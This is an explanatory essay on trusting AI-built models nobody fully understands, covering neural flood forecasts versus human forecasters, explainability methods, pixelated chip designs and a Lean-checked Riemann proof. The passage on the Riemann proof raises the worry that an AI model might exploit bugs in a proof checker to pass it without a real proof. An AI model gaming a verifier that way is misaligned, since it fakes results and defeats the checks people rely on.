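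ECMWF therefore trained AIFL in two stages. The network first learned from 40 years of reconstructed weather in more than 18,000 river basins, and then from real weather forecasts issued between 2016 and 2019. ECMWF tested it on about 2,000 rivers with gauges, using data from 2021 to 2024. Its median score was 0.66 on the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, average flow and variability. A perfect forecast scores 1 on both this measure and NSE, but scores on the two can't be compared.

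AIFL did at least as well as Google's model on 43% of about 1,200 rivers and worse on the rest. For floods up to the 50-year level, AIFL gave no false alarms, but it missed some floods, especially the rarest. Google's earlier model, by contrast, gave many false alarms for rare floods. An agency that fears losing public trust through false alarms might prefer AIFL, while one that can evacuate people cheaply would probably accept more false alarms to catch more floods.

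ECMWF also describes a success in January 2024, when AIFL predicted a 20-year flood on a small river in Belgium up to six days before the peak. A single selected example is weak evidence of how often AIFL predicts floods this early.

Daily models like Google's can miss flash floods, which may rise and fall within hours, because averaging over a day flattens the peak. *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an hourly model built by a team led from Penn State. The model uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The researchers add random noise to real records of rain and flow and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then fill in the missing part of a record, such as the next few hours of flow, to fit the latest gauge readings.

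The researchers trained the model on data from 516 US river basins from 1990 to 2003 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. It generally outperformed the best existing hourly networks, including at high flows. Like the comparison between AIFL and Google's model, this result shows that networks are improving but not whether they beat a forecaster.

### Networks against forecasters

At the US National Weather Service, forecasters run a process-based model, compare it with the latest observations and adjust it by hand to produce the official forecast. To find out whether a neural network should replace this process, researchers have to compare the network's forecasts with the official ones, not with the unadjusted model's.

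*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* (McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the FHNN with human forecasters. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours after they issued a forecast, and the network was significantly better after that. According to an earlier version, posted in 2024 as *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, both used the same imperfect rain forecast, so the network's advantage didn't come from having the actual future weather as input.

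A police chief deciding whether to close a road tonight should trust the forecaster, but a dam operator who needs several days to lower a reservoir would do better with the network. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) leaves out this distinction and calls the new approach more accurate than current methods across the United States. It also quotes Vipin Kumar, a senior author, as saying that the model respects "the fundamental laws of hydrology". The model's structure does reflect hydrological knowledge, but the loss function that Ghosh and colleagues give penalizes only errors in the predicted flow and does not force the network to conserve water.

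*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning models with the official forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center for up to 96 hours ahead. The official forecasts were consistently better, both for river flow in general and for flood alerts, even though the models used the weather that actually occurred while the forecasters had to work with biased weather forecasts.

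Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* adds that the comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022. It also notes that, as an exception, the learned models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy then fell quickly. This is almost the reverse of the Minnesota result, in which the forecasters did better at first and the network later.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. The FHNN has a part designed to take in recent flow, and it did best in cold, dry basins, where slow changes in snow and soil matter. Many California rivers rise quickly after heavy rain. Forecasters there may also have information that a network never receives, such as how much water a dam operator plans to release. Testing these guesses would require running the FHNN on the California rivers and comparing its forecasts with the same official ones.

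*Community HydroAgent* nevertheless states that systems involving forecasters "consistently outperform" networks on their own, even when the rain data contain large errors. It cites Tran and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Dong and colleagues. Tran and colleagues' results support the claim for California and Nevada, except at very short lead times, but the Minnesota result contradicts "consistently". A few lines earlier, *Community HydroAgent* cites a 2025 paper by McEachran and colleagues, apparently the one that reported the Minnesota result, but only for the point that forecasters rarely adopt a process-based model's output unchanged.

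Both comparisons were between a network alone and a forecaster using a process-based model. A forecaster using a network might do better than either, and McEachran and colleagues present their work as groundwork for such a combination. The simplest version would use the forecaster's predictions for the first 12 to 18 hours and the network's after that, smoothing the transition between them. The California results suggest that each forecasting center should test this on its own rivers before relying on it.

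*Community HydroAgent* instead tries to write down the forecasters' judgement. A language model compares a coming flood with similar past ones and estimates a range for its peak and another for its volume. The program then uses these ranges to choose settings for a process-based model, which calculates the flow. Human experts must approve the work at three points. For 14 floods on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the estimated ranges, with a 5% tolerance, contained the actual peak in 10 cases and the actual volume in 11.

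Without the language model's contribution, the median Kling-Gupta efficiency fell to 0.66, from between 0.72 and 0.75 depending on the language model. This test compares the program with a reduced version of itself, not with an experienced forecaster. The developers built the program because forecasters need years of experience to learn which corrections to make and often can't fully explain them to a colleague.

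## Can the builders find out how the network reached its answer?

Builders can usually find out which inputs a network depends on most. Finding out whether it has learned how the aquifer or river works is much harder. Some researchers apply explanation methods to a finished network, and others design models that people can understand from the start.

### Popular and unpopular wells

The Livermore researchers began to look inside their networks almost as soon as the networks worked. In 1993 they presented *Network dissection of neural networks used in optimal groundwater remediation*, about the networks that predicted the results of pumping patterns. In a 1995 analysis they sorted candidate well locations into popular and unpopular ones and found some where a well harmed the clean-up.

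If one location appears in 240 of the 250 best patterns and another in three, a manager who is short of money knows from this ranking which well to keep. But the ranking doesn't explain why a well helps or harms. A harmful well might draw pollution into clean ground or pull water away from a better-placed well, and the count would look the same in either case.

Counting how often a location appears in good patterns can also mislead. Suppose two neighbouring locations serve the same purpose, and every good pattern includes exactly one of them. Each then appears in about half of the good patterns and looks unremarkable, although a design with neither would fail.

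When the network is a surrogate for a process-based model, engineers can run that model with and without the puzzling well and compare where the plume goes. A flood forecaster can't run this kind of test on a real river, because nobody can repeat last year's storm with less rain.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

An invented example shows how the common methods work. A network predicts a river's flow F, in cubic metres per second, from the rain r and the wetness of the soil s, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weights happen to amount to

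F = 10 + 20r + 10s + 60rs

The last term is large because rain runs off wet ground. The network predicts 10 with no rain and dry soil, and 100 with heavy rain on wet soil. The builders want to know how much of the extra 90 comes from the rain.

Sensitivity analysis changes one input and records how the output changes. Removing the rain from the storm lowers the prediction by 80, and drying the soil lowers it by 70. These add up to 150, more than the total difference of 90 between the storm and the dry day, because both figures include the joint effect of rain and wet soil. Starting from the dry day, adding rain raises the prediction by only 20, and wetting the soil raises it by only 10. All four figures are correct, but no single number is the effect of rain, because that effect depends on how wet the soil is.

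Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve the adding-up problem. They add the inputs in every possible order and average the results:

rain = ½ × (20 + 80) = 50

soil = ½ × (10 + 70) = 40

The shares now add up to 90. A related method, integrated gradients, gradually moves all the inputs from the starting point to their actual values and adds up the sensitivities along the way. It also gives 50 and 40 in this example.

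The shares still depend on the starting point. If the starting point is a rainless day on wet soil, where the network predicts 20, rain accounts for all of the remaining 80 and soil for none. An explanation such as "rain caused 56% of this flood" therefore means little without its starting point.

### When rain and wet soil arrive together

A more serious problem arises if rain and soil wetness always rise together in the training records, so that r equals s. A second network that ignores the rain, F = 10 + 30s + 60s², and a third that ignores the soil, F = 10 + 30r + 60r², make exactly the same predictions as the first on these records. No test on similar records can tell the three apart, but their explanations and their predictions for a cloudburst on dry ground differ completely.

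| Network | Rain's share | Soil's share | Prediction for heavy rain on dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Uses only soil | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Uses only rain | 90 | 0 | 100 |

Each pair of Shapley values correctly describes its network, but at most one pair can correctly describe the river. Real rain and soil moisture aren't perfectly correlated, so real records help narrow down which pair that could be, though they help least with the unusual storms that matter most.

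A European Geosciences Union (EGU) blog post makes the same distinction. An input's importance describes how useful it is to one model trained on one dataset, and the input may only be a proxy for something nobody measured.

Accurate networks do make errors of this kind. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* examined LSTMs with strong predictive skill for 672 North American catchments. In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a brief rise in temperature raised the predicted flow, even without rain. Holger Maier describes a similar case in the University of Adelaide's *XAI benefits to hydrological modelling obscured by hype* (2024). A model built on a large dataset made very good predictions but had learned that rainfall reduces the flow of a creek.

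### Reading the memory

The invented snow cell in the discussion of flood forecasting has a real counterpart. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained a separate LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two US river basins. In one basin, 56% of the precipitation falls in freezing weather, and in the other none does. They compared the memory cells with the amounts of snow, soil water and groundwater that the process-based model Sac-SMA and its snow module had calculated for the same days.

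In the snowy basin, the value of one LSTM cell closely followed the snowpack. Integrated gradients showed that precipitation in freezing weather raised the value and sunshine lowered it. The value also fell as the days grew warmer. The LSTM had received weather data and river flow, but no snow measurements.

Kratzert and colleagues also worked out how many days of past weather affected each prediction. It was fewer than 20 in summer and 140 to 150 during the spring melt, long enough to include the first snow of the winter.

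The cells matched the groundwater store much better in the snow-free basin, although groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow there (44%, against 66% in the snowy basin). The researchers wrote that they could not explain this.

A network doesn't have to keep its snow in one cell. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, therefore looked at all the cells together. They trained a single LSTM on 669 British catchments and then fitted a weighted sum, called a linear probe, to its memory:

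estimated soil moisture = b + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₙcₙ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the values of the memory cells, and b and the βs are the same for every catchment. The probes explained over 80% of the variation in soil moisture and snow, neither of which the LSTM had received in training. The researchers then paired the cell values with soil moisture from the wrong catchment or the wrong time, to check that the probes weren't just picking up something general such as the season. They concluded that the information in the cells was specific to the place and time.

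This is good evidence that the LSTM's memory contains something like soil moisture. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM uses that information to predict floods, because the memory can hold information that doesn't affect the output. To test that, researchers would have to alter the memory and see whether the forecast changes in the right way. Both studies also compared the memory mainly with other models' calculations of snow and soil water rather than with field measurements.

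A probe is also limited to processes that hydrologists already know and have data for, as Lees and colleagues acknowledge. It would miss anything new that a network had learned about rivers.

### Six names for a flood

In *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026) tried to explain an LSTM's predictions with the kind of reason authorities give the public, such as a storm falling on wet soil. Their LSTM covers 5,203 river basins worldwide. They looked only at days in the top tenth of river flow.

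The method works as follows:

1. Shapley values divide each prediction among the inputs. With 14 weather and soil variables over 365 days, that makes more than 5,000 numbers per prediction.
2. The program divides the year before the prediction into seven periods, from the latest three days back to the older half of the year. It summarizes the numbers for each period and sorts the predictions into six groups with similar patterns.
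3. The researchers name the groups: subsurface flow, delayed snowmelt, steep saturated runoff, rainfall-runoff, wet-soil storms and convective flash floods.
4. A small network reads the LSTM's 256 internal numbers and gives the probability that the flood belongs to each group.
5. A last step multiplies the six probabilities by six weights, which depend on the basin, and adds them up to predict the flow.

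The six-group model's flows agreed with the LSTM's with a median NSE of 0.70. The LSTM's own median score against measured flow was about 0.60. Levinkopf and colleagues did not score the six-group model against measured flow, so how much accuracy it loses is unknown. The six-group model also outscored what they call a black box, 0.70 to 0.60, but that black box was another way of turning the same six probabilities into a flow, not the original LSTM.

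The names of the flood types don't fully describe what the probabilities mean. Because the six probabilities add up to 1, the prediction is a weighted average of six fixed flood sizes for that basin. If the size is 40 cubic metres per second for a wet-soil storm and 90 for a flash flood, a 70:30 mixture gives 55. The model can predict different sizes for two flash floods in the same basin only if it gives them different probabilities. Since the model imitates the LSTM fairly well, the probabilities must reflect a flood's size as well as its type. A 30% probability of a flash flood may partly mean that the flood is somewhat bigger than usual.

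The six weights also come from a neural network, which calculates them from 51 properties of the basin. A forecaster can read the weights but can't tell why the network produced those values.

Levinkopf and colleagues call the names candidates. Their hydrologist checked the names against samples from each group, and the team plans to refine them. They also warn that the method could produce "interpretable misinformation", a plausible explanation of a systematic error in the LSTM. The method would not prevent this, because the program learns to imitate the LSTM, including its errors.

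### What does a readable model cost?

The alternative is to build a model whose parts have a meaning from the start, such as the water-balance cells that Wang and colleagues tested on 513 US river basins. These models have one or two stores of water and between 7 and 27 adjustable numbers. With the best design for each basin, their median skill on the Kling-Gupta scale was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for a small LSTM. The researchers trained every model on one basin at a time, which puts the LSTM at a disadvantage because LSTMs do best when they learn from many rivers at once. On 15 US catchments, *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) also found that an LSTM was slightly better and more consistent than the best models of this kind, but they came close.

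Even a labelled part of a network may not represent what it is labelled as. Wang and colleagues built a store for snow and trained it on snow data, which it matched closely in snowy basins, with a median skill of 0.95. When they trained the same store only to predict river flow, it predicted flow well, but its median skill for snow was negative. The store's value was useful for predicting flow but no longer represented snow. Training on both targets improved the snow estimates but made the flow predictions somewhat worse.

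Still, faults are easier to find in a model like this. In another version, which had no snow store, Wang and colleagues let water enter or leave the ground through an unmeasured route. The median skill rose from 0.72 to 0.76, but the model was adding water in most snowy basins, apparently to make up for the missing snow store. A hydrologist can see the added water in the water balance and knows what to fix.

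Hybrid models use a neural network for part of the work, such as choosing the parameters of a traditional model. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on data from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on that period and on the warmer years from 2000 to 2023. The LSTM was the most accurate overall, followed by the hybrid. HBV, a traditional model, was far behind, with a median NSE of 0.53 to 0.56. In the warmer period, the LSTM's score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 and the hybrid's by at most 0.03. A planner who needs to predict flows in a warmer climate might therefore accept the hybrid's lower score.

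A hybrid's readable part doesn't necessarily explain its success, though. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers deliberately damaged that part and the network compensated almost completely. It also notes that one well-known hybrid averages sixteen copies of HBV, which together score 0.71, while a single copy scores 0.63. To understand that hybrid's answer, an engineer would have to follow sixteen different simulations of the same river.

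Xia's own model has 14 internal quantities and 35 parameters per catchment, and its daily calculations use no neural network. AI agents helped build it. They started from a simple model, looked for errors in its predictions, took a possible cause from the hydrological literature and tested a correction, all under rules such as the conservation of water. Xia kept the corrections that improved the predictions.

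| Model | Test | Its median score | LSTM's median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: one or two water stores | 513 US basins (Kling-Gupta skill) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Bohl and colleagues: hybrid | Historical and warmer years (NSE) | 0.68–0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Xia: 35 parameters | 602 British catchments (NSE) | 0.863 | 0.862 and 0.869 |
| Xia: 35 parameters | 593 US catchments (NSE) | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
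| Xia: 35 parameters | 505 Australian catchments (NSE) | 0.778 | 0.753 and 0.762 |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, but the last three rows suggest that a readable model need not be less accurate. The Australian result is the most convincing because Xia had not used those catchments to develop the model. Averaging three LSTMs puts them back ahead of an average of Xia's models, but only by 0.003 to 0.012, which hardly matters in practice. However, these scores are for daily flow in general, and a model with a good NSE can still miss floods.

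A person can't understand a model with 35 parameters at a glance either. Its advantage is that an engineer who doubts a prediction can look up the model's estimate of the water in the soil and compare it with a measurement.

### Testing the explanations in a simulator

Researchers can check an explanation by testing it where the right answer is known. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations*, did this for floods in which heavy rain and high sea levels coincide. They built four forecasting models, ranging from a neural network to a learned water balance. For each predicted peak, the models can divide the water level among rain, storm surge and tide, calculate the effect of a different scenario, and find how much more rain would raise the water to a high level.

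The researchers then used SWMM, a process-based model of urban drainage, to simulate a coastal network that drains through one outlet to the sea. They ran 150 test storms and repeated each with a single change, such as an extra inch of rain or a sea level one foot higher at the outlet. They gave the forecasting models the same changes and calculated

k = median of (change in the model's peak ÷ change in SWMM's peak)

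A perfect response gives 1, and no response gives 0.

| Change | k for the four models |
|---|---|
| One inch more rain | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| Sea one foot higher at the outlet | 0.00 for all |
| Gate, weir or pump held open or closed | 0.00 for all |

In SWMM, the higher sea level backed water up far inland, but in the forecasting models the effect reached only a short distance from the outlet. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate the explanations involving rain "supported in part" and those involving surge "shown wrong". On a second simulated network, all four models learned more than half of the effect of its valves, so the failure with gates and pumps isn't universal.

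The models' accuracy did not indicate how reliably they would respond to added rain. With the actual rain and sea levels as input, two of them differed by only 0.01 in NSE. But when the researchers added rain, one predicted a lower peak in about a fifth of the cases where SWMM's peak rose, ten times as often as the other. This adds to the doubt about Shi's gate schedules for the canals near Miami, because the schedules rely on a network's predictions of the gates' effects.

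Zheng and colleagues also tried to check explanations against historical records alone. To test their two checks, they fed the models only half of each change in rain or sea level, or the reverse of it, so that the responses had to be wrong. The looser check passed every half-strength version and even one of the reversed ones. They therefore grade these explanations "not checkable" for real rivers and canals, and refer to the simulator results for the same type of model. But those results come from two artificial drainage networks, and a real canal may behave quite differently.

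The explanations need future rain and sea level as separate inputs. Separating them barely reduced the neural network's accuracy, except in Houston, where the rain forecast was useless. The models with a built-in water balance lost more accuracy. For the Miami-Dade canals in 2019, the strictest of them had a median NSE of 0.752, compared with 0.811 for the neural network and 0.755 for a forecast that the water would stay at its current level.

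### Does explainable AI earn trust?

Explainable AI (XAI) methods try to show why a trained model gave a certain output. Dramsch, Kuglitsch and colleagues argue in *Explainability can foster trust in artificial intelligence in geoscience* (*Nature Geoscience*, 2025) that such methods can increase trust in AI's results and help more people to adopt it. ECMWF, where Dramsch works, gives some of the evidence in *Unlocking the black box*, its account of the paper. About 25.5% of research papers mentioned AI, but only 6.1% mentioned explainable AI. Many geoscientists said they valued explanations but lacked the time and resources to produce them. The paper's recommendations include asking for explanations when funding projects and reviewing papers.

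Explanations can expose bad data or a model that relies on a coincidence. But one finding fits poorly with the argument that the lack of explanations is the main thing keeping users away. In natural hazards and surveying, people made explanations a priority only when a paying user or a funder required them. If the argument were right, more users would probably ask for explanations.

A year earlier, Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *How much X is in XAI*. They argue that many XAI methods closely resemble sensitivity analysis, which hydrologists have long used, and that explaining a model has little value if it has learned the wrong relationships. Large networks often have thousands or millions of poorly determined parameters, so modellers should first make sure that the network reliably captures the relationships in the data. In the University of Adelaide's article,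 Maier adds that it "remains to be established" whether XAI gives insights that older methods don't.

They are largely right about the resemblance. In the example with rain and soil, both the Shapley values and the integrated gradients were averages of ordinary sensitivities. *Spatial sensitivity of river flooding to changes in climate and land cover* (Slater, Coxon and Brunner, 2024) uses a sensitivity analysis to study 1,268 British catchments and describes the study as explainable AI. Reading a network's internal states is a different method, but it isn't new either. Lees and colleagues mention a 2003 study that found nodes corresponding to fast runoff, groundwater flow and soil saturation.

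An old method can still be useful, and the critics are not against explanation. Two of them, Saman Razavi and Hoshin Gupta, co-wrote Panigrahi, Razavi and colleagues (2025), which develops a method from formal sensitivity analysis to find what drives a network's predictions. The method is meant to handle complicated relationships among the inputs, which many XAI methods ignore.

The doubt about new insight is harder to answer. Kratzert and colleagues found snow where hydrologists expected it, and their one surprising result remained unexplained. Lees and colleagues could find only what they looked for. Hydrologists may have learned more from neural networks' scores than from explanations of the networks. The LSTMs' success showed that ordinary weather data contain more information about river flow than traditional models had extracted, and Xia used the LSTMs' performance as a target for a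 better model that people can read. A review by Slater, Blougouras and colleagues lists variation in interpretations among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Trust is also worth having only if the model deserves it. A clear account of how storm surge raised the water would probably reassure an emergency manager, but in Zheng and colleagues' coastal simulation such an account would have been wrong for all four models. Dramsch wants a trusted body to make the final decision and to be able to re-examine doubtful results. That protects people only if the explanation helps the reviewer notice when something is wrong.

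Researchers have caught errors this way, as with the creek and the 672 catchments, but they had months, and a forecaster may have only an hour. Zheng and colleagues did no user studies, and Levinkopf and colleagues leave evaluation by their system's intended users to future work. To test whether the explanations help, researchers could give forecasters past storms, plant faults like the creek's in some of the networks, and count how many of these faults the forecasters catch with and without the explanations. They should also count the good forecasts that forecasters reject because the explanation looks odd.

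## Does it matter that nobody understands a design that works?

An explanation matters less when people can measure directly whether a design works, as they can with wireless chips. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published chip designs with metal parts that look random (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*). "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

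### From the wanted behaviour to a metal shape

Besides transistors, a wireless chip contains flat pieces of metal that guide, split and combine radio waves. Engineers usually pick a known shape and adjust its dimensions. Sengupta says in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* that this leaves designers "limited to the human imagination". The Livermore researchers had used almost the same words when praising their oil-field search.

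Inverse design starts from the wanted behaviour and looks for a shape that produces it. The method is close to Livermore's, with squares of metal in place of wells. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026) describes each step for a larger circuit, an amplifier for mobile networks. A flat piece of metal called a combiner joins the outputs of the amplifier's two transistors. The team divided the combiner's area into a 15 by 15 grid of squares, each either metal or empty, which allows 2²²⁵ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷.

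1. The team simulated the transistors to find the electrical load each one needs at full power and at one eighth of it. Formulas turned these loads into three complex numbers that specify how the combiner must behave.
2. A program simulated 77,000 random patterns. Each took about 24 seconds, and with four running at a time the job took 129 hours. Rotating and mirroring the patterns gave eight training examples per simulation.
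3. The team trained a convolutional network to predict a pattern's scattering parameters, which describe how much of a wave entering at one connection comes out at each of the others, and with what delay.
4. A genetic algorithm began with 4,000 patterns and improved them for up to 240 rounds, using the network's predictions to score them.
5. The team checked two winning patterns in the full simulator and built an amplifier with each.

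The score in step 4 depends on the error

e = max(Σ |error in real part|, Σ |error in imaginary part|)

summed over the scattering parameters. The smaller e is, the better the pattern. A full search scores up to 960,000 patterns, which would take the simulator about 67 days. The network needs about a second per round, or four minutes in all.

The two patterns look different but meet the same target, so there may be no good explanation for why a particular square is metal, except that the search happened to leave it that way.

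### What the measurements found

For the 2016 amplifier in this table, the designers specified the combiner in the same way but built it from conventional circuit elements. Efficiency is the share of the supplied electrical power that comes out as radio power.

| Amplifier | Efficiency at full power | Efficiency at one eighth of full power |
|---|---|---|
| Both new designs, simulated | Over 78% | Over 60% |
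| First new design, measured | 74% | 55% |
| Second new design, measured | 76% | 51–52% |
| 2016 design, measured | 68% | 52% |

Efficiency at reduced power matters most for a mobile network, because its signals peak only briefly and the amplifier runs well below full power most of the time. At reduced power, the new designs were at best slightly more efficient than the 2016 one, though the comparison isn't exact because the 2016 design worked at a lower frequency. Another earlier amplifier, with a more complicated circuit, reached about 64%, so the neural network's designs are good but don't beat everything engineers have built.

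Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that Sengupta's team also had its chips made, and that they performed better than existing designs. It also reports that many of the program's designs did not work. Chip designers can tolerate these failures because a bad design wastes only a simulation or, at worst, a prototype.

The measurements also exposed an error in the simulation. At reduced power, both amplifiers fell at least five percentage points short of the simulated efficiency. Engineers didn't need to understand the metal pattern to discover this, because they could connect the amplifier to a power meter and test it at every frequency and power level that mattered.

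The physics is also understood. The simulator solves Maxwell's equations, which describe how any of these patterns handles a wave, and the finished chip contains no neural network. But people lack a short account of what each piece of metal does.

### Why engineers still want the explanation

Sengupta has since tried to provide that account. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, point out that when such a design misses its target, or changes in manufacture, engineers have no established way to find out what went wrong. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the patterns as rows of text characters, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each one as an ordinary circuit.

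The model identified the main connections correctly in all 22 layouts. Its predictions of the electrical response had roughly the right shape, but placed features about 16% too low in frequency. It identified the frequency a pattern was designed for to within 15% in only three of eight cases.

The researchers then gave it seven designs that had missed their specifications. It could change at most twelve squares and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one design it recognised a large piece of metal as a capacitor plate connected only to ground, and changed two squares to connect the plate to the signal path instead. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels. The simulated loss was 0.46 decibels, which meant the design wasted about 10% of the available power, down from about 17%.

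Predicting the effect of an edit tests an explanation better than judging whether it sounds plausible, because a wrong account of the plate would probably have led to a wrong prediction. Across all the edits, the model predicted correctly in 21 of 26 cases whether the loss would rise or fall. But Zhou and Sengupta didn't compare the model with a simple search allowed the same five simulations and twelve squares, so the repairs alone don't show that understanding was necessary. They also tested the repairs only in simulation.

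The claim that "humans cannot really understand them" therefore seems too strong if it means they never will. It was fair in 2024, when nobody had yet figured out how the designs worked, and engineers could use the chips in the meantime.

### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians now have a similar problem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

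A day later Lean's users certified the proof as correct. A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone, normally a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four grounds for confidence:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
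- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check guards against a danger like the one in surrogate-based design, where a search can exploit the network's errors. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen a model do this without being asked to. But he had just written a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

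Checking that the problem is stated correctly is just as important as checking the solution. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have believed that a computer had checked the main theorem. Similarly, the teams at Tooele found good solutions to a badly written clean-up problem.

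The Riemann proof passed both kinds of check, so people can rely on the theorem before they understand why it is true, but they still want to understand it. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean".

A computer could similarly certify that a well field's design meets the pollution limit in MODFLOW. But even a perfect check of that calculation would leave the main uncertainty, which is about the ground itself. Lean can define the numbers in the Riemann hypothesis exactly, whereas engineers know the sand, silt and clay at a clean-up site only from some boreholes.

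### One aquifer, one dam

Engineers can't test a clean-up design on a copy of the aquifer, and the aquifer itself responds slowly. The targets at Wurtsmith were six years away, and the baseline plan for Hanford runs until 2038. The team found the amplifiers' shortfall when it measured them, but a clean-up with a comparable shortfall might look normal for years.

Clean-ups do give engineers some chance to correct mistakes. Monitoring wells can show a plume moving the wrong way, and the operators can change the pumping rates or drill another well. The mistake takes time and money to fix, and the pollution may spread in the meantime, but the harm is seldom sudden.

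A dam gives less warning. Nobody can test a release policy for Folsom Reservoir to the point of failure, because Sacramento lies downstream. Ordinary years don't provide the test either. The chance of meeting at least one 100-year flood in 30 years of operation is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

so about three out of four such dams would run for 30 years without a single test of the policy in the conditions that matter most. City sewers are somewhere in between. Chaohu has enough heavy rain for engineers to compare two ways of running the pumps within a few seasons, though not in a once-in-a-century storm.

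When people can't test a design, understanding it can partly replace the test. A hydrologist who understands why the winning design at Umatilla works can see that it depends on very permeable ground and ask for more measurements of permeability along the RDX's path before anyone drills. With only a list of wells and a good score, the hydrologist wouldn't know which measurement to ask for.

### Readable models or reliable ones?

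Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for models that people can understand from the start. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she objects to the common practice of building a black box and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. One that doesn't match perfectly is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when.

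She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as a proprietary program used by American courts. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs equally well.

In hydrology that condition is sometimes met. Xia's readable model predicted daily flow about as well as LSTMs did, so choosing an LSTM for that task is hard to justify. But other readable models were somewhat less accurate, and Rudin's rule doesn't settle what to do when the black box would correctly predict more floods.

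Her argument also fits clean-up designs poorly, because the finished well field is already readable and much of what is hard to understand comes from the search rather than the network. It applies most strongly to control policies, where the network itself makes the decisions. Ritter's readable reservoir rules are close to what she recommends.

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He thinks AI should be held to the same standard as medical treatments, which are justified by evidence that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London warns that demanding explanations can lead people to favour a plausible theory over a tested result.

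Medicine has good reason to be wary of convincing explanations. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The explanation was convincing, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. A large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. An engineer's convincing explanation of a plume could be just as wrong.

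But an accurate model can still be unsafe to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how a model trained on hospital records learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers also had a neural network that was more accurate than the alternatives, but they chose not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what else it had learned.

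London could fairly reply that the model's accuracy had been tested for prediction, not for deciding on treatment. But somebody has to notice that difference, and here people noticed it because one of the models was readable. Shi's gate schedules for the Miami canals raise the same problem, because they differ from the past decisions on which the network had been accurate.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that people can be justified in believing a black box's results if there is good evidence that its method is reliable. Such evidence can come from tests of the program, checks that its results survive small changes, its record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a justified belief is not yet a reason to act. A doctor who trusts a diagnosis still has to decide with the patient what to do.

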